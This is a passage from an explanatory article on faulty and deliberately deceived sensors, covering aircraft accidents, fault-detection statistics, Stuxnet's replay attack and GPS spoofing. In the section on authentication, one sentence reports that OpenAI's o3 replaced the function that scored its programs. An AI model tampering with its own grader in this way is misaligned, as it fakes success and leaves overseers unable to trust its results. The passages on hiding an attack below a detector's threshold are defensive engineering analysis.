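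Two minutes after the spikes began, the aircraft pitched down. The pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds, but the movement threw almost everyone without a seat belt at the ceiling. A weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The pilots returned the aircraft to its cruising altitude after the first drop and then diverted to Learmonth.

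The A330's designers reviewed, tested and simulated the flight-control system in 1991 and 1992 without finding this gap. It is known to have affected the path of only one flight, Flight 72, in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate that met the certification requirement for a failure of that severity. The units had produced this kind of spike only three times in 128 million hours of operation. These figures are reassuring only because the spikes were timed by chance. Someone who knew about the 1.2-second hold and could inject false values could have produced the same spacing deliberately.

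The spikes had begun two minutes before the first pitch-down, and the same unit had flagged its inertial data, such as pitch attitude, as invalid. A person watching all three units would have had good reason to stop trusting that one entirely. Airbus redesigned the algorithm, and the manufacturer of the units undertook to improve their built-in tests. The manufacturer could do little more because the investigators never established exactly what had triggered the fault. They judged a software bug, vibration, radio interference and several other causes unlikely, and they lacked the evidence to say whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had hit a chip.

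### A system that trusted one sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) used only one at a time. When the reading was high, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, found that the sensor supplying MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 was a recent replacement and that nobody had detected it was miscalibrated. On 29 October 2018, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after take-off from Jakarta, and the crew eventually lost control. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported that all 189 people on board died.

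The same sensor had caused similar trouble on the aircraft's previous flight. That crew used the checklist for a runaway stabiliser and landed safely, but according to the findings reproduced by BAAA, the log contained no record of the checklist or the continuous stall warning. As a result, the mechanics and the next crew lacked the information that would have helped them most.

Boeing's safety analysis had relied on pilots to correct an unwanted activation. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing followed regulatory guidance in assuming pilots would respond within three seconds, and did not examine the effects of repeated false activations. The Lion Air pilots took longer to respond, amid several alerts and frequent calls from air traffic control. KNKT concluded that the assumptions about pilots were wrong and did not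 fit Boeing's rating of the failure as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. *Final Report B38M (ET-AVJ) southeast of Addis Ababa Ethiopia 10 Mar 2019* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), describes a stall warning that began immediately after take-off for no apparent reason, and then four pitch-downs the crew had not commanded. The bureau attributed the loss of control to an erroneous reading from a single sensor.

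Foreign investigators disputed parts of this account. The NTSB, the American accident investigator, found that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and complained that the Ethiopian report left out the evidence. It also called the criticism of Boeing's documentation misleading, because Boeing had informed all 737 MAX operators about MCAS four months before the crash. FlightGlobal reported that France's BEA pointed to poor coordination between the pilots and their failure to reduce thrust. The resulting speed made the controls extremely hard to move by hand. These objections affect how the blame should be shared, but a bird strike strengthens the case against the design of MCAS, because no airline can prevent every bird strike.

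The heated room's thermometer read three degrees low but still responded to heat, so the heater eventually settled. A vane that has come off no longer responds to the aircraft's pitch, so lowering the nose could not bring the reading down, and MCAS acted again after the pilots had countered it.

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash. Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It also acts only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

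### What better sensors would have changed

In all of these accidents, something on board or in the control room already contradicted the false reading.

| Accident | False or misleading signal | Contradicting evidence | What better hardware could have done | What the design of the loop still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Lamp showed the command to close | Other control-room indications | Shown that the valve was open | Operators could cut emergency cooling because of the level in one tank |
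| XL Airways 888T | Two vanes frozen at cruise angles | Third vane; mismatch in calculated weight | Kept water out of the sensors | Two matching false readings disabled the protections without a clear warning |
| Qantas 72 | Spikes from one unit | Two healthy units | Made such spikes rarer | A second spike could pass at the end of the hold |
| 737 MAX | One vane reading too high | Second vane | Prevented the Lion Air sensor's miscalibration | One sensor could push the nose down repeatedly |

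The case for better hardware is strongest for Three Mile Island. A switch on the valve itself would have shown the operators that it was open, and they could have closed the valve behind it, as the Davis-Besse crew did. The switch would not have corrected the rule about the pressuriser level, which could have been just as misleading if the tank had leaked from another opening at the top.

Better hardware would have helped least on Qantas 72, because nobody knew exactly what to fix. The computers already had the two healthy readings they needed, so the remedy was to change the rule for using them. The 737 MAX crashes fall in between. A correctly calibrated sensor would probably have saved Lion Air 610, but if the NTSB is right that a bird hit the sensor on flight 302, that plane took off with a working sensor and lost it moments later.

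The second vane on the 737 MAX could reveal a disagreement but could not show which vane was right. Boeing could accept this because the aircraft can fly without MCAS, so the computer switches MCAS off when the vanes disagree. The A330's flight computers need an accurate angle of attack to function properly and must keep selecting a value after a sensor fails, so the aircraft has three units and the more complicated logic that failed on flight 72. The new MCAS also has limits that restrict the effect of a false reading even if the computer never detects it.

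Adding a third vane would not prevent every such error, because two bad vanes can outvote the good one. Satcom Guru's *737 AoA and redundancy* (2019), an engineer's analysis, points this out and cites the XL Airways accident as an example. Airbus' *Pitot probes obstruction on ground* describes the same problem with airspeed, where the computers reject the only accurate reading if dust or insects' nests clog two of the three probes identically. Three vanes protect against independent failures, but not against a shared cause such as a careless rinse, which can affect all of them. The A320's weight comparison was less vulnerable to such common-mode failures because one of its two estimates did not use the vanes. On flight 888T it detected the discrepancy, but it triggered only a message on a screen, while the protections went on using the frozen angles.

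## How do engineers detect and mask a faulty sensor?

The simplest protection against a faulty sensor is a second sensor that measures the same quantity. If two thermometers on the same wall differ by six degrees, at least one is wrong, but engineers can't tell which from the readings alone. A third thermometer usually reveals which one. If the three read 20.1, 19.9 and 26.0 degrees, a voting system rejects the third because the first two differ by only 0.2 degrees, while the third differs from both by at least 5.9.

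The controller also needs a single number to act on. The mean of the three readings is 22.0, about two degrees above the two that agree. The median, or middle value, is 20.1. Using the median masks the fault, so the controller can carry on almost as before without anyone identifying the failed thermometer. Engineers should still identify it, because the median gives no protection if a second thermometer fails in the same direction.

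Voting relies on sensors failing independently. If each thermometer has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty, the chance that at least two of the three are faulty is $3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3$, or about 3 in 10,000. If a shared cause, such as the rinse water that froze two vanes on the XL Airways A320, also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of upsetting all three, the total rises to about 13 in 10,000. Adding more thermometers would reduce the risk from independent faults but not the risk from the shared cause.

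Identical spares are also a wasteful form of redundancy. Beard (1971), in *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization*, gives the example of three gyroscopes at right angles, each measuring a vehicle's rotation about one axis. A fourth gyroscope parallel to one of them can replace only that one. If the designer tilts it to sense part of the rotation about every axis, it can make up for the loss of any one of the three, though this requires some extra calculation.

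### Replacing a sensor with a model

The tilted gyroscope works because geometry relates its reading to those of the other three. When the comparison comes from a model of the plant rather than a duplicate sensor, engineers call such a relation analytical redundancy. The A320's two calculations of its weight were an example.

Chow (1980), in *Failure Detection System Design Methodology*, divides these relations into direct ones, which hold among readings taken at the same instant, and temporal ones, which connect readings and commands at different times. To find a direct relation, start with the measurement equation $y = Cx + v + a$, in which $x$ is the unknown state, $v$ the noise and $a$ the false part. Then choose a matrix $V$ for which $VC = 0$ and multiply:

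$$Vy = VCx + V(v + a) = V(v + a).$$

The product $Vy$ does not depend on the plant's state, so it contains only noise and faults. Each row of $V$ gives a parity relation, and $Vy$ is the parity vector.

For the three thermometers, $C$ is a column of ones, and one suitable choice is

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Vy = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ -6.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

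A fault of size $f$ in one thermometer adds $f$ times that thermometer's column of $V$ to the parity vector $Vy$. The columns are $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, and only the third points in nearly the same direction as the observed parity vector, $(0.2, -6.1)$. The third thermometer is therefore probably faulty, with an error of about six degrees. If every thermometer read three degrees low, $Vy$ would not change.

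The number of independent relations among the readings equals the number of sensors minus the number of unknowns they measure. Beard's four gyroscopes measure three unknown rotations, which leaves one relation. Engineers can use it to detect that a gyroscope has failed, but its value at a single instant is not enough to identify which one.

A plant with no spare sensors can still have temporal relations. In the one-temperature room, with every heat flow known,

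$$y[k+1] - \alpha\,y[k] - u[k] = 0$$

apart from noise and faults. For a larger plant, the designer chooses $V$ to cancel the stack $C$, $CA$, $CA^2$ and so on, the same stack that appears in the test for observability. Chow shows that in a linear plant every sensor has at least one relation of this kind, linking its own readings over time with the commands. It serves as a self-test, provided that the actuators are working.

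Residuals derived from the same relation can behave very differently. Chow compares three ways of checking a vehicle's velocity sensor against its accelerometer, all based on the relation that velocity changes by acceleration times elapsed time. The numbers below come from applying his formulas to readings one second apart.

| Calculation | Velocity sensor jumps 5 m/s too high | Accelerometer reads 0.1 m/s² too high | Effect of noise |
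|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each change in velocity with the acceleration | 5 for one step, then 0 | Constant −0.1 | Does not accumulate |
| Add up the accelerations from a known starting velocity | Constant 5 | Falls by 0.1 every second | Accumulates |
| Filter that corrects its prediction by a tenth of the residual | 5, then shrinks by 10 per cent a step | Settles at −1 | Stays bounded |

A monitor that used only the first calculation would have one chance to detect the velocity fault. The second calculation preserves evidence of the fault, but the accelerometer's noise eventually obscures it. The filter is a compromise between the two calculations.

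An inaccurate model can make any of these residuals misleading. Suppose a room stays 20 degrees above the outdoor temperature and keeps 0.94 of that difference from one step to the next, but the model uses 0.95. The temporal relation then gives −0.2 at every step, exactly what a thermometer reading four degrees low would produce. Chow's remedy is to use the relations that engineers know best, such as the link between velocity and acceleration, which is true by definition, rather than the link between an aircraft's velocity and the aerodynamic forces on it, which comes from imperfect measurements. In *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, Chow and Willsky turn this advice into a minimax problem, in which the engineer chooses the relation with the smallest worst-case error.

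*Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems* (Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues, 2026) describes residuals geometrically. For a linear plant, all the healthy combinations of commands and readings lie on a flat surface, and a residual measures how far the observed combination is from it. For a nonlinear plant, the surface can be curved, so a linear residual, which assumes a flat surface, may be nonzero even when nothing is wrong.

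### When is a residual too large?

The chi-square test reduces all the components of a residual $r$ to one number,

$$g = r^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,r,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $r$ in a healthy system. Dividing by the covariance means that a deviation counts for more in a quiet component than in a noisy one. An alarm sounds when $g$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If each of the three thermometers has noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees, the parity vector above gives $g \approx 600$. Had the third thermometer read 20.2, $g$ would have been about 1.2.

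With Gaussian noise and no fault, $g$ follows the chi-square distribution, so the designer can calculate how often noise alone will cause an alarm. For a residual with two independent components, the probability is $e^{-\tau/2}$ at each step. Bueno, Chow and colleagues studied a test with this distribution on a simplified model of the F-8 aircraft in *A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital Flight Control System* (1975). Their method calculates the signature that each kind of failure would leave in the residuals for each possible recent start time, and finds the one that fits best. The calculated false-alarm probability was 8.2 per cent at a threshold of 5, 0.7 per cent at 10 and 0.09 per cent at 14. At these thresholds, a monitor making ten independent checks a second would raise a false alarm about every 1.2 seconds, 15 seconds and 110 seconds, respectively.

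The higher thresholds delay detection. When the pitch-rate sensor shifted by one standard deviation, the test with a threshold of 5 detected the shift immediately in both simulated runs. With a threshold of 14, detection took seven steps in one run and nine in the other. Detecting a shift of ten standard deviations took at most one step at any of the thresholds. The choice of threshold therefore matters most for small faults, which the chi-square test handles badly because it evaluates each residual without using earlier ones.

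The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, remembers. For a residual with one component, it keeps two running totals:

$$S^+[k+1] = \max(0,\; S^+[k] + r[k] - b), \qquad S^-[k+1] = \max(0,\; S^-[k] - r[k] - b).$$

The test subtracts the allowance $b$ from each total at every step, so ordinary noise seldom builds up. A persistent bias larger than $b$ adds more than the test subtracts, and the test raises an alarm when either total exceeds the threshold. The run below uses made-up residuals with a noise standard deviation of 1, an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4. A steady bias of +1 starts at step 5. Each total includes the residual from its own step.

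| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual $r$ | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Chi-square statistic $r^2$ | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 1.96 | 0.49 | 3.61 | 0.16 | 2.56 | 1.44 |
| Upper total $S^+$ | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

CUSUM raises an alarm at step 10. The chi-square test doesn't detect the fault at any step, even with a threshold of 3.84, which would cause false alarms in 5 per cent of steps when the sensor is healthy. The upper CUSUM total grows by an average of 0.5 per step (the bias minus the allowance), so a typical delay would be about eight steps.

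Anand and colleagues list one of the tests in between, which keeps a weighted average of past residuals in which older values count for less. If all the weight goes to the newest residual, the method becomes the chi-square test.

A CUSUM test accumulates small residuals over time, so it can detect a small sensor bias, but it also reacts to small errors in the model. In the heated room, a thermometer that read three degrees low left the Kalman filter with a steady residual of only −0.6. A CUSUM test with an allowance of 0.3 and a threshold of 4 would detect that bias in about 13 steps. But the model's error in the room's heat retention (0.95 instead of 0.94) leaves a residual of −0.8 in the same filter, and the test would raise a false alarm about an accurate thermometer in about eight steps.

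### Which sensor is it?

An alarm from a filter that combines all the sensors does not show which of them failed. To find the faulty one, engineers can run several estimators side by side, each leaving out a different sensor. If one sensor is faulty, its error contaminates every estimator except the one that leaves out that sensor.

With the three thermometers, the estimator that excludes the first uses readings of 19.9 and 26.0, and the one that excludes the second uses 20.1 and 26.0. Only the estimator that excludes the third uses readings that agree, so the third thermometer is faulty and the controller can immediately use that estimator's value of 20.0. In a larger plant, each estimator is a Kalman filter or similar observer, and the monitor compares their residuals over time.

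This works only if the remaining sensors still determine the state and provide extra information to check it. With two thermometers, each estimator has one reading and can check it only against the model, which may be enough. In steady flight, for example, the lift equation from the XL Airways accident could give a third estimate of the angle of attack from the aircraft's weight and airspeed. That estimate might show which of two vanes was wrong. Engineers must also assume a limit on the number of faults when they design the bank. Ten sensors need ten estimators if one may fail, but 45 if any two may fail together.

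Beard proposed a more efficient arrangement that uses a single detection filter, whose error signals indicate where the failure is. He proved that a designer can always build a filter to detect any one failure in the observable part of a linear plant. Detecting many failures with the same filter is harder unless the sensors measure the whole state.

By the mid-1970s there were enough failure-detection methods to need a guide. Alan Willsky's *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975, published in a journal in 1976) covered filters built to be sensitive to particular failures, statistical tests on ordinary filters' residuals, and models in which the plant jumps between modes. His later paper *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* (1984) concentrated on methods that use several filters and methods that examine residuals.

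Researchers later applied much of this work to attacks, and Sheikhi and colleagues include stealthy manipulation in their definition of a fault. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* describes how researchers adapted parity relations and banks of observers to detect attacks, and it adds a second residual. The usual residual compares the sensors' readings with their predicted values. The second compares the command with the one the control law would give for the estimated state. The paper models an attacker who alters signals on the network between plant and controller. In this model, attacks affect a different part of the combined command and sensor data than faults and model errors do, so a monitor with both residuals can distinguish them even when they look alike in the readings alone.

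### Estimators that tolerate bad readings

Robust estimation instead limits the harm from bad readings without first identifying them. Statisticians measure this tolerance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of readings that must be corrupted to move the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. For the mean of $n$ readings, it is $1/n$. If the third thermometer read 2,600 instead of 26, the mean would be 880. The median would still be 20.1, and two of the three thermometers would have to be corrupted to move it without limit. With many readings, the median's breakdown point is about one half.

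The median ignores how far apart the readings are, which wastes information when all the sensors are healthy. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed an estimator that behaves like the mean for small errors and more like the median for large ones. It chooses the value $m$ for which

$$\sum_i \psi(y_i - m) = 0, \qquad \psi(e) = \max(-c,\; \min(c,\; e)).$$

No reading can pull with a force above $c$. With $c = 0.5$, the third thermometer pulls with a force of 0.5, so $(20.1 - m) + (19.9 - m) + 0.5 = 0$ and $m = 20.25$. The answer would be the same if that thermometer read 2,600. Huber's theory assumes that most errors are roughly Gaussian and that a minority may be gross. The method tolerates a minority of wild readings of one quantity, but if only one sensor measures the wall temperature, limiting its pull cannot correct a wrong reading.

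H-infinity filtering makes no assumption about the probability of errors. It treats disturbances and sensor noise as unknown signals with finite energy, meaning the sum of their squares over time, and guarantees that

$$\sum_k |x[k] - \hat{x}[k]|^2 \;\le\; \gamma^2 \left( \sum_k |w[k]|^2 + \sum_k |v[k]|^2 \right),$$

with a further term on the right for the error in the initial estimate. The designer looks for a filter with a small $\gamma$. This protects against disturbances whose statistics nobody knows, including ones that arrive in the worst possible pattern. But the guarantee scales with the disturbance. A sensor error of 2,600 degrees has enormous energy, so the bound permits an enormous estimation error, and a single bad sensor can break the estimate just as it breaks the mean.

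A set-membership estimator assumes known limits on every error and keeps all the states that those limits allow. If three thermometers, each accurate to within half a degree, read 19.9, 20.1 and 26.0, the first two place the temperature between 19.6 and 20.4, and the third places it between 25.5 and 26.5. No temperature satisfies all three, which proves that at least one sensor has exceeded its limit. A chi-square test cannot prove a fault, because it assumes Gaussian noise, which can produce any value, however rarely.

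The proof depends on the accuracy limits being right, and when they are wrong the method can fail without warning. Suppose the room is at 20.0 and the third thermometer reads 20.8, an error larger than its assumed limit. The three intervals now overlap between 20.3 and 20.4, so the estimator raises no alarm and returns a range that looks more precise than before but excludes the true temperature. Wider limits would prevent this, but they would also make the estimate less precise and let larger faults go undetected.

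### After the alarm

How much a monitor must determine about a failure depends on what the controller will do next. Chow describes a failure by its type, starting time and size. If a spare sensor is available, the monitor only has to identify which sensor to replace. If the controller must keep using the degraded sensor, the monitor must also estimate the size of the error so that the controller can subtract it. Repairing a Kalman filter's estimate also requires the starting time, because the error has been affecting the estimate since then.

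The mildest response, fault accommodation, changes the controller's internal settings but keeps the same sensors and actuators. Control reconfiguration changes which signals the controller uses. One version keeps the original controller and adds a block that calculates the missing reading from the remaining sensors, so the controller receives the kind of signal it was designed for. Beard instead recalculated the feedback gains during operation. His first aim was to keep the loop stable, and he used observability to determine in advance which sensors a plant could do without. He also assumed that the computer doing this was completely reliable.

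When the remaining sensors are not good enough, the controller can fall back to a simpler mode. Boeing's revised MCAS switches itself off, and a spacecraft may enter a safe mode with few functions. Fallback has drawbacks. In the heated room, for example, running the heater at a fixed power keeps a three-degree thermometer error from affecting the room, but a cold spell that integral action would have cancelled now cools the room by ten degrees. If the alarm was false, the controller has given up good feedback without any benefit. Even if the alarm was correct, the faulty thermometer might have done less harm than the cold.

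Chow notes that a test which responds quickly to abrupt changes must also be sensitive to noise, so designers cannot simply choose the fastest detector. He assigned penalties to false alarms, delays and blaming the wrong component, and looked for the rule with the lowest expected total. The optimal rule proved impossible to compute, so he developed approximations that use only a sliding window of recent residuals.

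### An opponent who knows the test

To calculate Chow's expected losses, engineers need to know how often each failure occurs. They can't estimate this from past failures if an attacker adapts to the detector. Anand and colleagues usually assume a worst-case adversary who knows the plant, the controller, the test and its threshold.

Without noise, a residual held at 0.5 never adds to the running total of the CUSUM test with an allowance of 0.5. In the room with the Kalman filter, that residual corresponds to a thermometer error of 2.5 degrees, which an attacker can introduce gradually and maintain indefinitely. Lowering the allowance would shrink the error the attacker can hide, but it would also cause more false alarms from noise and model errors.

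Redundancy still makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to falsify more sensors. Anand and colleagues give the example of a motor whose controller receives speed and torque measurements. A motor can produce only so much torque at a given speed, so an attacker who falsifies only the speed may report an impossible combination. To stay hidden, he has to falsify the torque as well. But an attacker who controls all the related sensors can still make their readings consistent.

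An attacker can also exploit the controller's response to an alarm. Suppose one of the three thermometers has failed and the controller has rejected it. An attacker who controls one of the remaining two can make it differ from the other by six degrees. The controller detects the disagreement but cannot determine which thermometer is right, so it falls back to fixed power. The attacker can then wait for a cold spell, when that power may be too low.

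## How are sensors deceived on purpose?

An attacker can make the thermometer in the heated room read low by intervening in any of four places. He can hold an ice pack next to it, so that a working thermometer correctly measures air that is colder than the rest of the room. He can disturb the thermometer, as the radio transmitter disturbed the incubator's sensor. He can change the reading on its way to the controller, or in the controller's memory after it arrives. All four add the same false part $a$ to the measurement $y = Cx + v + a$, so a monitor that receives only $y$ cannot distinguish them. But most defences protect only one of these places.

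| Where the false value enters | Example | Where it has occurred | Would authenticating the sensor's messages stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical quantity | Covered rain gauges; counterfeit satellite signals | In the field | No |
| Sensing element | Sound that disturbs a drone's gyroscope; radio waves in an incubator's sensor | In laboratory tests | No |
| Data in transit | A forged text message to an aircraft | Described by auditors as a possible attack | Yes |
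| Receiving computer | Malware written to replace readings inside controllers at an Iranian uranium plant | Released in the field, with uncertain success | No |

### What authentication proves

To authenticate readings, the sensor and the controller share a secret key. For reading number $k$, with value $y$, the sensor uses the key to compute a short tag, $t = \mathrm{MAC}_{\text{key}}(k, y)$, and sends $k$, $y$ and $t$. MAC stands for message authentication code, a function that nobody can feasibly compute without the key. The controller repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. An attacker on the network who changes 17 degrees to 20 cannot produce the new tag, and if he resends an old reading, the controller can reject it because its number has already been used. Encryption hides the readings, which makes an attack harder to plan, but does not by itself stop someone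 from altering them.

An ice pack held against a thermometer defeats message authentication without breaking the cryptography. The thermometer measures 17 degrees and computes a valid tag for that reading, so the controller accepts it, though the rest of the room may be at 20. The tag proves only that the reading came from that thermometer. After checking the tag, the controller stores the reading in memory, where malicious software can overwrite it. OpenAI's o3 did something similar when it replaced the function that scored its programs. Digital signatures can protect the controller's software too, but only while the signing keys stay secret.

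Some important systems lack even the protection of authentication. In *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found weak authentication and encryption in the text messages that pilots and air traffic controllers exchange. Someone could, for example, send an aircraft a fraudulent message cancelling its clearance.

### Stuxnet's two attacks

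Stuxnet was malware aimed at the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran. The plant fed uranium gas through cascades, groups of 164 linked centrifuges whose fast-spinning rotors break if the pressure or speed is wrong. Technical analyses describe two attacks on different controllers, one that changed the pressure and one that changed the rotors' speed. According to these analyses, the pressure attack recorded normal readings and replayed them to the operators, although the usual account attributes the replay to the speed attack.

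That attack came first. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis for the security company Symantec, describe a version that somebody submitted to a malware-scanning service in November 2007. It targeted the controllers that operated the cascades' valves. The code first waited for steady operation, which included 300 consecutive snapshots with no change in certain valves. It then copied the controller's inputs once a second for 21 seconds and began closing valves, so that gas kept flowing in but could not get out. If the recording started at step $k_0$, the plant's own control program now received

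$$\tilde{y}[k] = y[k_0 + (k \bmod 21)].$$

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that this program kept running on the recorded inputs, but its commands no longer reached the valves. The control-room screens and any software alarms received the same recording. The malware waited until the pressure near the gas inlet exceeded five times its expected value or one of several time limits expired, the longest of which was about two hours.

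A replay can pass the tests in the previous section because the attacker waits for steady operation. When nothing changes, a Kalman filter predicts steady readings, and the recording supplies them with real sensor noise of the right size. If an engineer had changed a set point during the attack, the readings would not have responded. A controller can exploit this weakness by adding a small secret signal to its commands and checking whether the readings respond. Stuxnet's loop was also vulnerable to detection because it repeated every 21 seconds, and readings from many noisy sensors would hardly ever repeat exactly.

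The replay did not affect the pressure controllers, because they read their sensors directly. Each stage of a cascade had its own controller, which opened an exhaust valve when the pressure rose too high. Langner infers, with some uncertainty, that the malware rewrote the controllers' calibration so that they converted every sensor signal into a normal pressure reading. If so, the pressure sensors themselves worked correctly throughout.

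The second attack, in versions from 2009 and 2010, changed the rotors' speed. According to Langner, it raised the speed from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later, it took 50 minutes to slow the rotors to 120 and bring them back up. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* gives the extreme frequencies as 1,410 and 2 hertz, which are the same speeds in revolutions per second.

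The two analyses disagree about how the malware hid this attack. Symantec reports that the malware recorded the earlier frequencies and played them back to WinCC, the Siemens monitoring software. Langner denies that the speed attack replayed anything. On his account, it suspended the normal control program, so the controller's memory kept the last normal speeds and any display would have shown those. They may partly be describing different computers, because Symantec locates the playback in a Windows library between the controller and the display, while Langner's evidence comes mainly from the controller's code. With either method, the display would have shown a constant, normal speed, but Langner could not establish whether Natanz used WinCC to monitor speeds.

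Both analyses place the 21-second recording in the valve attack only. Symantec had found the valve code incomplete and inactive in the 2010 version, but Langner (2011) thought it implausible that anyone had disabled it on purpose. The discovery of the older version 0.5 largely settled this disagreement, because it contained the complete attack. Langner later agreed that the newer versions carried the valve code without running it.

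Nobody outside Iran knows how much damage either attack did. Langner notes that the number of infected controllers is unknown and that the problems inspectors reported in 2009 could have had other causes. He also points out that the malware could not falsify what people in the hall heard. Anyone without ear protection would have heard at least 164 centrifuges slow almost to a stop and speed up again.

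### Counterfeit satellite signals

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals. For each satellite $i$, it multiplies the apparent travel time by the speed of light $c$ to get a distance,

$$\rho_i = |p - s_i| + c\,b,$$

where $p$ is the receiver's position, $s_i$ the satellite's position and $b$ the error in the receiver's clock. The position has three coordinates, so there are four unknowns and the receiver needs four satellites. Any others provide parity relations, which can expose one satellite that disagrees with the rest. But a spoofer who imitates every satellite as it would appear from some false position satisfies all the equations, and the residual is zero.

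Spoofing is practical because the real satellite signals are weak. In *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, the CNN journalist Katie Hunt compares their power to that of a couple of light bulbs. They travel more than 20,000 kilometres, and received power falls with the square of distance, so a transmitter 20 kilometres away with a similar antenna needs only a millionth of the power to match them. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026) adds that solar effects and faulty equipment on nearby frequencies can degrade such weak signals even without an attacker.

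Authenticating the satellites' messages would prevent a spoofer from forging them, but it would not fully protect the position. An attacker could receive the genuine signals and rebroadcast them late. A delay of one microsecond adds 300 metres to $\rho_i$ but leaves the message authentic.

Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with noise, so the receiver cannot report a position. The controller can usually recognise that it has lost a measurement, whereas spoofing supplies a plausible but wrong one. The *GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance*, which a working group prepared for pilots in 2024, warns that a spoofing encounter typically starts with jamming, which makes the receiver more vulnerable. A receiver that has lost the real signals has to search for them again and may find the stronger counterfeit signals first.

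A false position affects more than the map. IATA's *Safety Risk Assessment GNSS Interference*, from the airlines' trade association, lists the terrain warning system, the aircraft's position broadcasts and its text link with controllers among the systems that rely on GPS position or time. The terrain system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground, so a false position beside a mountain can trigger a pull-up warning at a safe altitude. The clock also goes wrong because the receiver calculates $b$ from the same signals as $p$. These systems may therefore agree with one another and all be wrong, which makes spoofing a common-mode failure.

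The crew's best evidence comes from instruments that do not use satellites. Boeing (2026) lists abnormal differences between ground speed and airspeed among the observed effects. The difference should equal the effect of the wind, so a value that implies a 300-knot wind suggests that the satellite-derived ground speed is false. In guidance summarised in AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*, the FAA tells pilots to cross-check against such sources and report interference to air traffic control at once. The FAA also warns that the effects of spoofing can persist after the false signal ends, so pilots should not assume that every system has recovered.

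One pilot told Hunt that crews sometimes switch off terrain alarms, disconnect clocks from GPS and navigate by ground-based beacons. Switching off the terrain alarm prevents false warnings but would also prevent a real one. Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation, fears that pilots will stop trusting the alarm even when it is on. The FAA guide lists the same danger, and RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* quotes the FAA's warning about delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts.

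Most of the interference is military and aimed at drones and missiles, not at the aircraft and ships it also affects, so many of the false positions are easy to recognise. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that after the first US-Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026, ships' navigation systems showed them at airports and a nuclear power plant. A spoofer who wanted to mislead a particular ship could start from its true position and gradually move the false one away, like the attacker who introduced the thermometer's error slowly.

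### How common is it?

GPS interference affects about 900 flights a day worldwide, according to Benoit Figuet, whose company SkAI Data Services has tracked it since 2024. Hunt reports this figure without separating spoofing from jamming, so the number of spoofed flights is lower by an unknown amount.

The shipping intelligence firm Windward found interference with more than 1,100 vessels in the Gulf on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. By 7 March its count had passed 1,650, a rise of 55 per cent in a week, according to *GPS Jamming Explained* (Shukla, 2026). Lloyd's List Intelligence recorded 1,735 incidents affecting 655 vessels between the start of the war and 3 March, with daily incidents rising from 350 to 672. Windward counted more ships in one day than Lloyd's List Intelligence did in four, so the two firms must define or detect interference differently. Both recorded a steep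 increase, but neither measured spoofing alone. In November, jamming was still affecting up to 1,000 ships a day near the Strait of Hormuz, and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation, according to *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026).

Interference also occurs far from war zones. According to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, spoofing caused an incident around Dallas airport in 2022 that delayed more than 230 departures, and jamming caused one at Denver the same year. GAO's September 2026 audit found that the FAA had identified these threats but could not monitor all of them in real time, so the FAA investigates incidents only after someone reports them. Seven of the eight radio-dependent systems GAO examined had no completed formal risk assessment (Ryan, 2026, *GAO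 Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps*). The US Department of Transportation accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations.

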